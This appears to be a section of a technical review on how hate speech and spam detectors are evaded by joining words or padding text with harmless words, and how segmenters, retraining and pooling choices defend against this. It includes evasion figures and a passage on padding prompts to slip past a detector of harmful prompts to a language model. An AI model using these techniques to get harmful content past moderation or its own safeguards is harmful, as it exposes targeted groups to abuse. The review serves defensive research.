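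### Models that treat the space as a character

Some tokenizers cut text at spaces and discard them, but the tokenizers of many large language models treat the space as a character and attach it to the front of the following word. They typically cut "I hate you" into "I", " hate" and " you".

Deleting the spaces still changes the tokens. " hate" and "hate" are separate vocabulary entries, just as "hate" and "##hate" are in BERT, and a tokenizer of this kind can also split "Ihateyou" in the wrong places. But "hate" without a space in front is more common than "##hate". It occurs at the start of a text, after an opening quotation mark and after a hashtag sign, so the model is trained on more examples of it. A language model is also trained on far more text than a detector's training set contains, and that text includes many joined words.

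Byte-level models read text as bytes instead of word pieces, so deleting spaces can't make a tokenizer split the words in the wrong places. "I hate you" is ten bytes, and "Ihateyou" is the same sequence without the two spaces. Jezabek and Singh consider tokenizers that split at spaces likely to be vulnerable when someone adds or removes spaces, and they single out models that take in characters directly as an alternative. A byte-level model still has to learn where words begin and end, and if all its training text had spaces, it may have learned to rely on them.

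### The missing-boundary test in HateCheck

*HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) contains the best-known test of joined words on hate speech detectors. Most test sets are samples of real posts, and an overall score on such a sample reveals little about what a detector gets wrong. HateCheck instead uses functional testing, a method from software engineering in which each test checks one ability. It has 29 tests, 18 with hateful texts and 11 with non-hateful texts that resemble them.

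To decide what to test, the researchers reviewed earlier studies and interviewed 21 employees of 16 British, German and American organisations that work on online hate. They then wrote short sentences, mostly from templates with a slot for one of seven groups, such as women, Muslims or immigrants. Ten trained annotators checked the labels, five per sentence. If fewer than four of the five agreed with the intended label, the researchers removed that sentence and all others from the same template. This left 3,728 sentences.

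One test covers missing word boundaries, with 141 hateful sentences such as "Deathto all" followed by the name of a group. The researchers ran it on four detectors. Two were BERT models, one fine-tuned on the tweets of Davidson and colleagues and the other on about 100,000 tweets from a 2018 collection by Founta and colleagues. The others were Perspective, with its "identity attack" score and a threshold of 0.5, and SiftNinja, a commercial moderation service. The table shows the percentage of hateful sentences each one caught:

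| Test | BERT, Davidson tweets | BERT, Founta tweets | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plainly stated hatred | 88.6 | 90.7 | 98.6 | 7.9 |
| Missing word boundaries | 68.1 | 51.1 | 80.1 | 13.5 |
| Swapped letters | 69.9 | 58.6 | 88.7 | 11.3 |
| Missing letters | 59.3 | 47.9 | 74.3 | 0.0 |
| Spaces between letters | 43.9 | 37.6 | 74.0 | 22.5 |
| Numbers for letters | 48.0 | 43.9 | 68.2 | 16.2 |
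| All 18 hateful tests | 75.5 | 65.5 | 89.5 | 9.0 |

Missing word boundaries lowered the detection rates of the two BERT models by about 20 and 40 percentage points, and Perspective's by about 18, compared with plainly stated hatred. The three models missed 45, 69 and 28 of the 141 sentences, respectively. SiftNinja missed 122, but it did slightly worse on plain statements. It detected so little hate overall that its result doesn't show how joined words affect it.

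The drop of up to 40 points probably overstates the effect of the missing space. The plain statements all express strong dislike ("I hate" followed by a group), whereas the joined sentences also include threats and other forms of hate, some of which these models classified less accurately even with normal spelling. The drop is only 7 to 14 points from each model's average over all the hateful tests, but that average includes the altered spellings, so this comparison understates the effect. A fair comparison would match each joined sentence with its own spaced original.

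For the BERT models and Perspective, joined words were the second-easiest of the five altered spellings to handle, after swapped letters. In the 2018 experiment, removing spaces was the most damaging change for word-level detectors. At least two differences could explain this. First, the 2018 program deleted every space, whereas "Deathto all" has lost only one and keeps "all" and the group name intact. Second, BERT splits an unknown string into pieces, while a word-level model discards it. The collapse of the German BERT-based system after all spaces were removed also suggests that the number of missing spaces matters a great deal.

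### Language models on joined words

ChatGPT did much better than these detectors in 2023. Das, Pandey and Mukherjee (2023), in *Evaluating ChatGPT's Performance for Multilingual and Emoji-based Hate Speech Detection*, gave the model gpt-3.5-turbo a definition of hate speech and asked it to answer yes or no for each sentence. They used the English HateCheck and a later multilingual version with 36,582 sentences in ten other languages, eight of which have a missing-boundary test. The percentages correct were:

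| Language | Plainly stated hatred | Missing word boundaries |
|---|---|---|
| English | 99.3 | 99.3 |
| German | 99.3 | 99.4 |
| Dutch | 99.3 | 98.2 |
| Portuguese | 100 | 96.3 |
| Spanish | 100 | 96.3 |
| French | 100 | 94.0 |
| Italian | 96.4 | 93.2 |
| Hindi | 95.7 | 91.8 |
| Polish | 97.9 | 83.5 |

In English, joining words made no difference. In the other languages it usually lowered ChatGPT's score by a few points, but in Polish the drop was more than 14. Part of the Polish drop comes from the 5.1% of sentences for which ChatGPT gave no label, but it still labelled about 11% of the joined sentences non-hateful. ChatGPT rarely misclassified sentences with joined words, but in six of the nine languages they were harder for it than the other four altered spellings, sometimes by a tiny margin.

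These scores are somewhat inflated, because ChatGPT also labelled a lot of harmless text as hateful, especially in Hindi and Arabic. A model that labels text as hateful too readily will catch more hateful joined sentences whether or not it can decipher them.

*A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) reports results for three open models, averaged over many different definitions of hate speech in the prompt. Error rates on joined sentences were 3.4% for Llama-3, 16.3% for Flan-T5 and 29.6% for Mistral, compared with 2.3%, 19.9% and 25.4% on plainly stated hatred. Flan-T5 did slightly better on the joined sentences, and the missing spaces account for at most about 4 points of error in the other two models. The paper also raises the possibility that HateCheck had leaked into Llama-3's training data. HateCheck is public, so the same could be true of other recent models, and it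 would make them look more robust than they are.

The most recent results, from September 2026, are in *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026). Wang and Song ran four language models from Chinese companies (DeepSeek Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Hy4 Preview and MiniMax M3.1 Flash) on all 3,728 English sentences. The models' balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on hateful and on non-hateful sentences, was between 0.953 and 0.966.

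Wang and Song give no separate score for missing boundaries, and the overall figures can't show how well a model handles them. The 141 joined sentences are only 5.5% of the hateful ones, so a model could miss all of them and lose less than 3 points of balanced accuracy. MiniMax, however, missed only two of the 325 hateful sentences about women that come from HateCheck's shared templates. Those templates include joined sentences, so missing spaces can explain at most those two misses.

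Hy4 missed 32 hateful sentences about women, nine of which had altered spellings. But it tended to miss the plain and respelled versions of a statement together (the correlation between the two errors was 0.55), which suggests that the problem was its judgment rather than the spelling. In its explanations, Hy4 often described hostility towards women as only personal dislike, but labelled the same sentence about another group as hate speech.

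A separate experiment supports the idea that current models can usually recognize words despite odd spellings. *Social Perceptions of English Spelling Variation on Twitter* (2025) asked language models for the standard form of respelled words, and most models got every one right. However, the test used single words, and its prompt included an instruction to look for a standard spelling, which moderation prompts usually lack.

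Robustness studies do not always include boundary removal. Abusaqer and Saquer (2026), in *Multiclass Hate Speech Detection with RoBERTa-OTA*, tested a RoBERTa-based detector on six kinds of noise: deleted, substituted and inserted characters, deleted words, abbreviations and slang. None of the six targets the spaces between words or adds harmless words. Their detector also has no label for ordinary speech, because it sorts hateful tweets by the kind of group they attack. Noise can make it choose the wrong group but can't make it label a hateful tweet harmless, so even a perfect score would be little evidence that it resists evasion.

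### Hashtags, compounds and languages without spaces

Boundary removal is easy to define for "I hate you" because English spelling requires two spaces there. In other cases it is less clear whether anything has been removed.

Hashtags join words because the format doesn't allow spaces, so a hateful hashtag isn't necessarily an attempt to evade detection. Röttger and colleagues note that their missing-boundary test resembles hashtags, and one of their interviewees had seen highly Islamophobic ones in circulation. Hashtags affect a word-level model the same way deliberate removal of spaces does, so a detector has to handle joined words even if nobody is trying to fool it. But a hashtag starts with a # sign, and Röttger and colleagues used this to split hashtags into words with a program when they prepared the training data for their BERT models. "Deathto" has no such sign, so a detector that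 handles hashtags well may still fail on it.

In standard German, compound nouns are written as one word, so "Hassrede" (hate speech) has no space between "Hass" (hate) and "Rede" (speech). German speakers constantly form new compounds, and a word-level model treats each new one as an unknown token even though it is spelled correctly and nobody has deleted a space.

Recognising German compounds of two or three nouns evidently does little to prepare a detector for a whole sentence without spaces. ChatGPT's 99.4% in German is consistent with an advantage from compounds, but its English score was practically the same. The result for the German system that Wunderlin tested is evidence against such an advantage.

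Chinese, Japanese and Thai don't normally put spaces between words, so there are none to delete. A word-level detector for these languages must first use a program to split the text into words, and an attacker would have to cause errors in that program in some other way. The multilingual HateCheck has no missing-boundary test for Mandarin. Its Mandarin spelling tests instead replace characters with others that sound the same, break characters into their components, or write them in Latin letters.

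Boundary removal therefore breaks the spelling rules of a particular language, and the same string of letters can be an evasion in one language and correct spelling in another.

### What unspaced text costs the reader

Deleting spaces is only useful to an attacker if people can still read the result. Eye-tracking experiments have generally found that English readers slow down considerably without spaces, which normally help them recognise words and decide where to look next. Part of the slowdown is habit, since readers of Chinese and Thai manage without spaces between words.

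HateCheck provides direct evidence that a sentence keeps its meaning when a single space is missing. At least four of five annotators recognised each joined sentence in the final test set as hateful. Annotators could also flag sentences as unrealistic, but they flagged only 23 of the 3,901 sentences in the original set, and no two annotators flagged the same one. Jezabek and Singh also checked by hand that people could usually still classify their altered texts correctly, including those with joined words. Partial removal therefore meets the label-preserving condition, at least for short sentences and attentive readers.

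Removing every space has less support. Gröndahl and colleagues argue that an attacker mainly wants the message to reach its target, even if it takes effort to read. That is reasonable for a short insult. HateCheck's sentences average about nine words, but the Wikipedia comments in the 2018 experiment average 84, which would be hard to read without spaces. An annotator is paid to decipher such a comment, but someone scrolling past has no reason to try unless the first few words are legible enough to attract attention.

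## Putting deleted word boundaries back

A reader understands "Ihateyou" by working out where the spaces belong. Developers can have a program do the same before the text goes to the detector. They can also delete the spaces from every text, so that joined and ordinary writing look alike, or train the detector on examples with the spaces removed.

### Deleting every space

Developers can make spaces irrelevant by deleting them from all the training texts and from every post the detector judges. "I hate you", "Ihateyou" and "I ha te you" all reach the detector as "ihateyou" and get the same score, so an attacker gains nothing by adding or deleting spaces.

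Gröndahl and colleagues treat removing all spaces as an option only for character-level models. A character-level model can still find "hate" in the joined string, but for a word-level model, removing the spaces would have the same effect as attacking every text. A subword model such as BERT would get each post as one long string, and most of what it had learned from ordinary spaced text would no longer apply.

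The method requires retraining the detector on text without spaces, because deleting spaces only from incoming posts would have the same effect as the attack. It also discards information, because "therapist" and "the rapist" become the same string and can be distinguished only by the surrounding letters. In the 2018 experiment, the method lowered the character-level detectors' hate-class F1 by at most 0.03. But those detectors classified Wikipedia comments, which are long enough to contain plenty of other evidence, and the drop might be larger for short posts.

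### Searching for the most probable split

A word segmenter is a program that puts missing spaces back. Its output is ordinary text, so any existing detector can use it without retraining.

A string of n letters has n − 1 gaps, and each gap either gets a space or doesn't, which makes 2^(n−1) possible splits. "ihateyou" has 128. The segmenter looks for the most probable one. In the simplest version, the probability of a split is the product of the probabilities of its words, which come from counting words in a large collection of text. Suppose these are 0.02 for "i", 0.0002 for "hate", 0.01 for "you", 0.00005 for "ha" and 0.00001 for "te". Then:

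- "i hate you" has a probability of 0.02 × 0.0002 × 0.01, or 4 in 100 million;
- "i ha te you" has a probability of 0.02 × 0.00005 × 0.00001 × 0.01, or 1 in 10 trillion.

The correct split scores 400,000 times higher than the alternative. Each additional word multiplies the score by another small number, so the method favours a few common words over many rare ones.

A program can easily check 128 splits, but a string of 100 letters has more than 10^29. *Word segmentation from Peter Norvig*, dwickwire's repost of notes by the computer scientist Peter Norvig, gives a shortcut based on the fact that the probability of a split is the probability of its first word times the probability of the rest. The program therefore needs only the best split of each possible ending, which it can store and reuse. The best split of "you" has a probability of 0.01, so the best split of "hateyou" has a probability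 of 0.0002 × 0.01 = 0.000002, and the best split of the whole string has a probability of 0.02 × 0.000002. If the program also limits word length, the work grows in proportion to the length of the text instead of doubling with every letter.

Better segmenters also consider which words tend to follow each other. "seemytherapist" could be "see my therapist" or "see my the rapist", but "my the" is very rare in English. According to its documentation, *Python Word Segmentation*, the free library WordSegment uses counts for 333,000 words and 250,000 two-word phrases, drawn from a trillion words of web text.

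Even a list that long lacks many surnames and most foreign words, so the segmenter must also assign a probability to strings that aren't on it. If that probability is zero, the segmenter will split an unlisted name whenever the parts are on the list. But if it gives "ihateyou" a probability above 4 in 100 million as a single unknown word, it will leave the insult joined.

### How often segmenters are right

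Hashtags provide a good test because they are joined text from real social media. Maddela, Xu and Preoţiuc-Pietro (2019), in *Multi-task Pairwise Neural Ranking for Hashtag Segmentation*, compared several methods on 9,447 hashtags. An answer counted as correct only if the whole hashtag was right:

| Method | All hashtags | Single words | Several words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search using word frequencies from books | 68.4% | 65.0% | 71.2% |
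| Search using word sequences from tweets | 90.1% | 91.9% | 88.5% |
| Best neural model | 92.4% | 93.0% | 91.9% |
| People | 98.6% | 99.2% | 98.0% |

The book-based search split 35% of the single-word hashtags, which it should have left alone. Most of the improvement came with the switch to a search that used word sequences from tweets, and the neural model added only a couple of points. The best model still split 7% of the single-word hashtags, and its accuracy fell to 82.1% on hashtags of more than three words.

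General language models can also restore word boundaries without special training. *Zero-shot hashtag segmentation for multilingual sentiment analysis* (Rodrigues, Inuzuka and colleagues, 2021) used GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, to rank possible splits. The top-ranked split was correct for 75.9% of the hashtags in one collection and 85.2% in another, and the correct split was among the top two for 90.2% and 97.0%. A detector could therefore score the top two splits for hate and keep the higher score, although this would also give it two chances to mistake a harmless string for hate.

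A fully joined post is much longer than a hashtag. Bast, Hertel and Mohamed (2020), in *Tokenization Repair in the Presence of Spelling Errors*, took 10,000 Wikipedia sentences and replaced about one word in ten with a misspelling. In one version they deleted all the spaces, and in another they added or deleted only a few. The table shows the percentage of sentences with completely correct spacing:

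| Method | All spaces missing | A few spacing errors |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 4.1% | 86.9% |
| WordSegment | 32.0% | 32.0% |
| Search using words and word pairs | 68.6% | 68.6% |
| Best neural model | 89.0% | 98.3% |

The first column is too pessimistic for hate detection because it counts a sentence as wrong if a single space is out of place, while a detector needs only the words that matter. The best model's F1 for individual spaces was 99.4%.

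The second column is more worrying because nearly 87% of these sentences already had correct spacing, and the two simpler methods made the spacing much worse. They ignore the existing spaces, so their scores are the same in both columns. The best model takes the existing spaces into account and changes one only if the evidence is strong enough.

Its training text also contained misspellings. This mattered because models trained only on clean text tended to split misspelled words, for instance turning "unwnted" into "unw nted". An attacker could exploit this weakness by combining typos with deleted spaces.

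Speed is no longer much of an obstacle. The best model of 2020 needed 2.6 seconds per kilobyte on a graphics processor. The tool in *Fast Whitespace Correction with Encoder-Only Transformers* (Bast, Hertel and Walter, 2023) processes more than 200 kilobytes per second and reaches an F1 of up to 99% on text without spaces.

None of these figures measures how much more hate a detector would catch. The closest evidence comes from sentiment analysis, where average recall rose from 62.3% to 64.3% on the 3,384 tweets in which the model of Maddela and colleagues split a hashtag. The gain is small, but a hashtag is usually a small part of a tweet. Restoring the spaces in a post whose words are all joined could help a detector more.

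*Segment First or Comprehend First?* (2025) points out that large language models can use the meaning of a whole passage to choose between splits. But a model that can split a joined sentence this way can probably also classify it as hateful or not, as ChatGPT's results on HateCheck's joined English sentences suggest. Segmentation is therefore most useful for older or smaller detectors.

### Training on joined text

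A word-level model trained on "ihateyou" learns only that one new word, so "ireallyhateyou" is still an unknown token. This is why retraining failed for the word-level detectors of Gröndahl and colleagues. Retraining should work somewhat better when attackers delete only one space, because short joins such as "ihate" recur in different posts.

A subword model has a better chance because the pieces of one joined sentence also appear in others. It can learn that "##hate" means much the same as "hate" if the training data contains enough different joined sentences.

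Jezabek and Singh kept the trained classifier unchanged and replaced its tokenizer. Their replacement reads one character at a time, predicts where each subword ends, and produces a vector for it. They trained it on 64,000 sentences from books, some with misspellings or with spaces added or deleted, to imitate the output of BERT's tokenizer on the clean versions. On film reviews attacked with letter and space edits, BERT's accuracy rose from 38.8% to 56.8%, but on unaltered reviews it fell from 91.4% to 86.2%. The method did better on Yelp reviews, where accuracy under attack rose from 70.4% to 89.8% with no loss on clean text.

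For toxic language, the most encouraging results are in Korean. In *Obfuscation Rules for Detecting and Detoxifying Korean Toxicity*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) took 2,294 pairs of toxic and neutral sentences and altered both sentences in each pair in the same ways. The alterations include changed spacing, reordered syllables, lookalike symbols and emojis. When trained on the original sentences, XLM-R, a multilingual subword model, had an F1 of 95.06 on clean text but only 53.66 on altered text. Training on the altered sentences raised these scores to 96.30 and 89.57.

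The study gives no separate score for spacing. The same rules produced the training and test sentences, so the model might still fail on a new trick. HateBERT, an English model, improved much less, from 65.88 to 71.65.

A study of HateCheck shows what can happen when only the hateful side has odd spelling. Luz de Araujo and Roth (2022), in *Checking HATECHECK*, first trained BERT models on ordinary tweets, then on part of HateCheck. To find out whether the models had learned anything general, they left out parts of the test set in turn and tested on those:

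- When they left out one of the 29 tests, such as missing word boundaries, accuracy on it improved on average. The models had still seen related tests, such as swapped letters.
- When they left out one of the seven target groups, accuracy on that group improved even more.
- When they left out a whole class of tests, such as all five altered spellings, accuracy on it did not improve.

Macro F1 on ordinary tweets also fell significantly. So training on some kinds of altered spelling may help with others, but training on negation or threats evidently doesn't help a model recognize joined words. These results are averages over very different tests, so they don't show how large the gain was for missing boundaries.

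A tweet asking for a scholarship had a space between every letter in its first five words. The model gave it a 98.46% probability of being non-hateful before training on HateCheck and 1.39% afterwards. All of HateCheck's altered spellings occur in hateful sentences, so the model had probably learned to treat strange spacing as a sign of hate. A detector trained on joined insults without joined compliments could similarly learn to treat joined words as a sign of hate.

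Luz de Araujo and Roth (2023), in *Cross-functional Analysis of Generalisation in Behavioural Learning*, found that mixing ordinary data into the second round of training limited the damage and improved results on unseen tests. Their three tasks didn't include hate speech. They also used a training penalty that suits this problem well, because it compares the model's predictions for the original and altered versions of a text:

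loss = −Σ p log q

Here p is the probability the model gives each label for the original, q is the same probability for the altered version, and the sum runs over all labels. If the model gives "I hate you" a 0.9 probability of being hateful but "Ihateyou" only 0.2, the loss is 1.47 (using natural logarithms). If it gives both 0.9, the loss is 0.33. Applying this loss to "I love you" and "Iloveyou" as well would discourage the model from treating a missing space as evidence for or against hate.

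### False alarms

A filter that looks for abusive words anywhere in a string will find one in "therapist". A segmenter should do better, because it compares the probability of the split with that of the whole word. If "therapist" has a probability of 0.00001, "the" 0.05 and "rapist" 0.000001, the whole word is 200 times as probable as the split. The segmenter loses this protection when a word is missing from its word list, as some names always will be.

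Aggarwal and Zesch (2022), in *Analyzing the Real Vulnerability of Hate Speech Detection Systems*, recall that Richard Gaywood couldn't use his name on an online service because it contains "gay". They warn that programs for undoing disguised spellings could have similar effects. A segmenter could easily split "Gaywood", since "gay" and "wood" are both far more common than the surname. Bast and colleagues' best model had the most trouble on Wikipedia with names, foreign words, inconsistent punctuation and compounds such as "offseason".

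A segmenter should therefore leave most text alone and run only on hashtags and on long strings that aren't in a large dictionary. It should also keep any string that is already a word. *Friend Recommendation based on Hashtags Analysis* (2020) follows this rule for "worldwide", which could also be "world wide", and its method split only 8 of 387 trending hashtags wrongly. For other strings, developers can require the split to be more probable than the original by some margin. A larger margin keeps more names intact but misses more joined insults.

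Developers can measure the false alarms by running the detector on a large random sample of ordinary posts, with and without the segmenter, and counting the posts that the detector flags only with the segmenter. HateCheck's missing-boundary test can't measure these false alarms because all of its sentences are hateful.

When hate is rare, a segmenter can add more false alarms than correct detections even if it seldom causes errors on ordinary tweets. At the rate Tonneau and colleagues estimated, a million tweets contain about 2,900 hateful ones. Suppose that 1% of these have joined words and the segmenter lets the detector catch all 29. If the segmenter also causes the detector to flag 0.1% of the ordinary tweets, it adds about 1,000 false alarms. To add no more false alarms than correct detections, it would have to cause them on fewer than about 3 in 100,000 ordinary tweets.

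The overall false alarm rate can also hide which users are wrongly flagged most often. Developers should count false alarms separately for posts with uncommon surnames and for each language their users write in, since a segmenter built on English word counts will make most of its mistakes on those names and on other languages.

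## Why added harmless words lower the score

Restoring the missing spaces in "Ihateyou love" gives "I hate you love", which still contains the added "love". Benign word insertion leaves the original words unchanged, so a segmenter has nothing to repair. The detector still receives "hate", but the added word lowers the score.

The added text can take several forms:

| Added text | Example |
|---|---|
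| Random dictionary words | "I hate you gasket plinth" |
| Common words | "I hate you dog cat" |
| Words typical of ordinary speech in the training data | "I hate you good nice" |
| One word of opposite sentiment | "I hate you love" |
| Repeated harmless text | "See you at the station. I hate you. See you at the station." |

Some added words lower the score because the detector counts them as evidence of ordinary speech and weighs them against the hateful words. Neutral words can also lower the score in any detector that averages over the text, because the extra length dilutes the hateful signal. The examples with "dog cat" and "good nice" come from Aalto University.

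### Evidence that adds up

Naive Bayes, a simple classifier once popular in spam filters, shows where the weight of a word like "love" comes from. It assumes that words occur independently of each other within each class. The log-odds that a text is hateful are then a sum:

z = log [P(hate) / P(ordinary)] + Σ log [P(word | hate) / P(word | ordinary)]

The first term in the sum depends on how common hate is overall. Each word in the text then adds a term that compares how often that word occurs in hateful and in ordinary training texts. If "love" makes up 1 in every 1,000 words of hateful text and 11 in every 1,000 words of ordinary text, its term is log(1/11), or about −2.4.

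Logistic regression also adds up weights, but training adjusts them together to fit the labels instead of counting each word separately. In the toy detector introduced earlier, "love" also has a weight of −2.4. "I hate you" sums to 1.8, so "I hate you love" sums to 1.8 − 2.4 = −0.6. The score drops from 0.86 to 0.35 and the detector passes the text, even though "hate" still contributes +2.2. Because the detector only sums single-word weights, which give the same total in any order, it can't take into account that "love" isn't connected to anything in the sentence, as a reader would.

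When each added word is weaker evidence that a text is harmless, it takes more words to lower the score by the same amount. "Dog" and "cat" are outside the toy detector's vocabulary, so each counts as an unknown token with a weight of −0.3. "I hate you dog cat" sums to 1.2 and scores 0.77, still above the threshold. Adding six unknown words instead of two would bring the sum to 0, and a seventh would make it negative. Adding a known word with a weight of 0 would not change the score, however often it appeared.

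The same arithmetic applies to character-level detectors. Adding a space and "love" to a text creates 25 new runs of one to five characters, each with its own weight.

### Which classes the detector compares

Gröndahl and colleagues say the three-class detector is resistant to added words because its main non-hateful class is offensive speech, which everyday words don't indicate. This doesn't explain why the added words don't move a hateful tweet into the third class, "neither", where everyday words are common.

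An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose a tweet's score for "hateful" is 1 point above its score for "offensive" and 7 points above its score for "neither". Someone adds 30 everyday words, each equally common in hateful and offensive tweets but 22% more common in tweets that are neither. Each word reduces the lead over "neither" by log 1.22, or about 0.2, and doesn't affect the lead over "offensive". After 30 words, the lead over "neither" has shrunk from 7 to about 1 and the lead over "offensive" is still 1, so the tweet is still labelled hateful.

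The two-class version of the same data merges "offensive" and "neither" into a single class. Only about 18% of the tweets in the merged class are "neither", so each everyday word is only about 4% more common there than in hateful tweets, and thirty of them shift the sum by about 1.2. But most of the merged class is offensive tweets that resemble the hateful tweet, so the hateful class might lead by only 1 point. Adding the thirty words then changes the label, which it did not do with three classes.

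The explanation depends on hateful tweets being much further from "neither" than from "offensive". That is plausible for tweets full of abuse, but less so for hatred expressed politely. Even with that distance, a three-class detector can be fooled, because 36 added words would move the tweet in this example into "neither".

### Dilution

Many neural detectors compute a value for each token and then combine these values into one for the whole text, a step known as pooling. Whether neutral words matter depends largely on how the detector does this:

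- Mean pooling takes the average over all tokens.
- Max pooling keeps only the highest value.
- Attention takes a weighted average, Σ αₜsₜ, where sₜ is the value of token t. The weight is αₜ = exp(aₜ) / Σ exp(aⱼ), where aₜ is a relevance score that the model computes for each token.

For "I hate you", take the toy detector's word weights as the values: 0, 2.2 and 0.6. For attention, let the relevance of each word be twice its value. Adding neutral words with a value of 0 then gives these results:

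| Neutral words added | Mean pooling | Max pooling | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.93 | 2.20 | 2.11 |
| 3 | 0.47 | 2.20 | 2.04 |
| 30 | 0.08 | 2.20 | 1.57 |
| 300 | 0.01 | 2.20 | 0.47 |

With mean pooling, adding three neutral words halves the signal. Detectors that divide word counts by text length have the same problem. A few neutral words have little effect on attention because each gets a tiny weight, but the weights of 300 such words add up. Neutral words don't affect max pooling.

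Words that count as evidence for ordinary speech can lower the score with either attention or max pooling. Attention gives more weight to words that are relevant to the decision, and "love" may be one of them. If the model gave "love" the same relevance as "hate", the pooled value of "I hate you love" would be about −0.09. In practice, max pooling works on vectors and takes the highest number at each vector position. "Love" can therefore raise the number at a position that the detector treats as a sign of ordinary speech, even though the number from "hate" stays the same at its own position.

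Maini, Kolluru and colleagues (2020), in *Why and when should you pool?*, tested these methods on film and product reviews. They trained LSTMs with and without pooling, then added random Wikipedia sentences to the test reviews. Accuracy fell sharply with mean pooling and with no pooling, but much less with max pooling or attention. The version without pooling processed each text in both directions and used only the final state from each direction, so it did worst when sentences were added on both sides of the review.

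The position of the added words may help explain why the LSTM's score fell far more than the CNN+GRU's on the same racism and sexism tweets in the 2018 experiment. All the added words came at the end, so a network that relied mainly on its final state would have processed up to 50 irrelevant words just before classifying the tweet. Nobody has tested this explanation.

Dilution can't lower an average score below the average of the padding itself. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) describes a detector that identifies harmful prompts from a language model's internal activations. Adding harmless sentences pushed the mean score below the original threshold, but it levelled off well above the scores of harmless prompts, so a lower threshold caught the padded prompts again. A weighted average that favoured the most harmful-looking tokens stayed constant regardless of how much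 harmless text was added. The lower threshold could still fail if someone chose padding with strongly negative scores instead of neutral text.

### The same problem in spam filters

Email spammers were adding innocent words to their messages years before the 2018 experiment. *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (Graham-Cumming, 2006) reviews the early evidence, which was mixed. In 2002 Paul Graham, a pioneer of naive Bayes spam filters, argued that neutral words would not be enough. He said spammers would need "especially innocent words", such as the names of the recipient's friends, which they had no way of knowing. Graham-Cumming's own test in 2004 supported this argument, as only 0.04% of his spam messages with random words got through.

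That same year, however, Wittel and Wu got spam past the SpamBayes filter by adding 100 random words, or just 50 common ones. Another filter, CRM-114, resisted both attacks. Critics objected that the test emails had very little header information, which spam filters normally rely on heavily.

In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), Lowd and Meek measured how many added words it takes to get spam past a filter. They trained a naive Bayes filter and a logistic regression filter on 500,000 emails that Hotmail users had labelled as spam or legitimate, and tested them on 10,000 later emails. They set both filters to block 10% of the emails labelled legitimate. That rate is high, but some of these apparent errors were emails that users had mislabelled.

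To compare the filters, Lowd and Meek rescaled the weights so that the median blocked spam message scored exactly 1 above the threshold. Added words whose weights sum to −1 are then enough to free the median message, and with it half of the blocked spam. A word with a weight of −0.01 does 1% of the work. The table shows how many words each method needed:

| Added words | Naive Bayes | Logistic regression |
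|---|---|---|
| Random dictionary words | No number is enough | No number is enough |
| Most frequent English words | 898–1,920 | 845–2,110 |
| Words much more frequent in English text than in spam | 112–257 | 149–735 |
| Words found with 3,000–4,300 test messages | 59 | 20 |
| Words found with 62,000–69,000 test messages | 29 | 9 |

The ranges come from using four different collections of English text. A collection could work well against one filter and badly against the other. Reuters news articles, for example, gave the best list for naive Bayes (112 words) but the worst for logistic regression (735). Attackers who could send test messages and see which ones got through avoided this guesswork and needed no more than about 30 words for either filter.

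Hateful posts are rare, and they don't end in lists of unrelated words unless their writers are already trying to evade detection. Little in the training data would therefore lead a detector to treat such words as evidence of hate speech. In email, however, adding random dictionary words made messages look more like spam. By 2004, most email was spam and a lot of it already contained random words, so an average dictionary word had become weak evidence of spam.

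Common words also seem to work better against hate speech detectors than against spam filters. In the 2018 study, adding an average of 30 such words seriously reduced the performance of most of the detectors. One likely reason is that 30 words is more than a typical tweet contains. The spam filters also used many features from the message headers, which added words don't change. The comparison is only rough because the two studies used different measures.

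The logistic regression spam filter missed 31% less spam than the naive Bayes filter, but it was easier to fool once attackers could test it. Its strongest innocent word had a weight of −0.63, compared with −0.13 for naive Bayes. When Lowd and Meek trained it with a heavier penalty on large weights, attackers needed 60% to 100% more words, but it was still more vulnerable than naive Bayes. They expected an even heavier penalty to make it less accurate on ordinary mail.

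### Repeating a comment's own harmless words

Kurita, Belova and Anastasopoulos (2020), in *Towards Robust Toxic Content Classification*, tested added text on more modern detectors, including one built on BERT. Their additions, which they call distractors, repeat harmless parts of the comment itself. To find these parts, they trained a logistic regression on 1.78 million comments and listed the 50,000 words most strongly associated with toxicity. A program then split each test comment at a random point, took the longest run of unlisted words it found in each part, and appended both runs to the comment.

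They also altered the listed words by scrambling letters, substituting similar-looking characters from other alphabets, or replacing a word with a similarly spelled one. The test data were Wikipedia comments (Jigsaw 2018) and tweets (OffensEval 2019). Here is the recall on toxic texts, before and after distractors and character changes together:

| Detector | Jigsaw, unaltered | Jigsaw, altered | OffensEval, unaltered | OffensEval, altered |
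|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.822 | 0.344 | 0.621 | 0.246 |
| LSTM with fastText word vectors | 0.902 | 0.485 | 0.633 | 0.350 |
| LSTM with ELMo word vectors | 0.887 | 0.569 | 0.596 | 0.350 |
| BERT | 0.914 | 0.597 | 0.721 | 0.342 |

The researchers checked whether people still found the altered comments toxic. Ten native English speakers rated 80 comments each, and nobody saw both versions of the same comment. The 800 ratings covered 200 comments, half of them toxic. Raters judged the original more toxic than the altered version in 14% of cases, and the overall difference was not statistically significant.

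This is better evidence than the 2018 experiment had, but it doesn't prove that every label was still correct. Each version got only two ratings, and half of the comments weren't very toxic to begin with. If all the cases where the original seemed more toxic were among the 100 toxic comments, they would make up 28% of those comments. Some of these cases probably reflect ordinary disagreement between raters.

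BERT's drop from 0.914 to 0.597 says little about harmless words, because the character changes caused nearly all of it. Separate tests of each change gave BERT the following recall:

| Change | Jigsaw 2018 | OffensEval 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.914 | 0.721 |
| Distractors only | 0.882 | 0.650 |
| Distractors only, after retraining on distractors | 0.904 | 0.650 |
| Character changes only | 0.608 | 0.313 |
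| Both | 0.604 | 0.342 |

(The paper gives BERT's recall on Jigsaw with both changes as 0.597 in one place and 0.604 in another.)

Distractors alone lowered BERT's recall by about 3 points on the Wikipedia comments and 7 on the tweets. On the tweets, recall was slightly higher with both changes than with character changes alone, but the test set has only 860 tweets, so small differences mean little.

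Kurita and colleagues explain that distractors only dilute the toxic signal, whereas altering a toxic word removes it. The distractors also repeat words already in the comment, which are mostly neutral. The 2018 padding instead added new words, taken in one version from the non-hateful training texts. BERT's small losses therefore show that it is robust to repetition, but not that it would be robust to words like "love".

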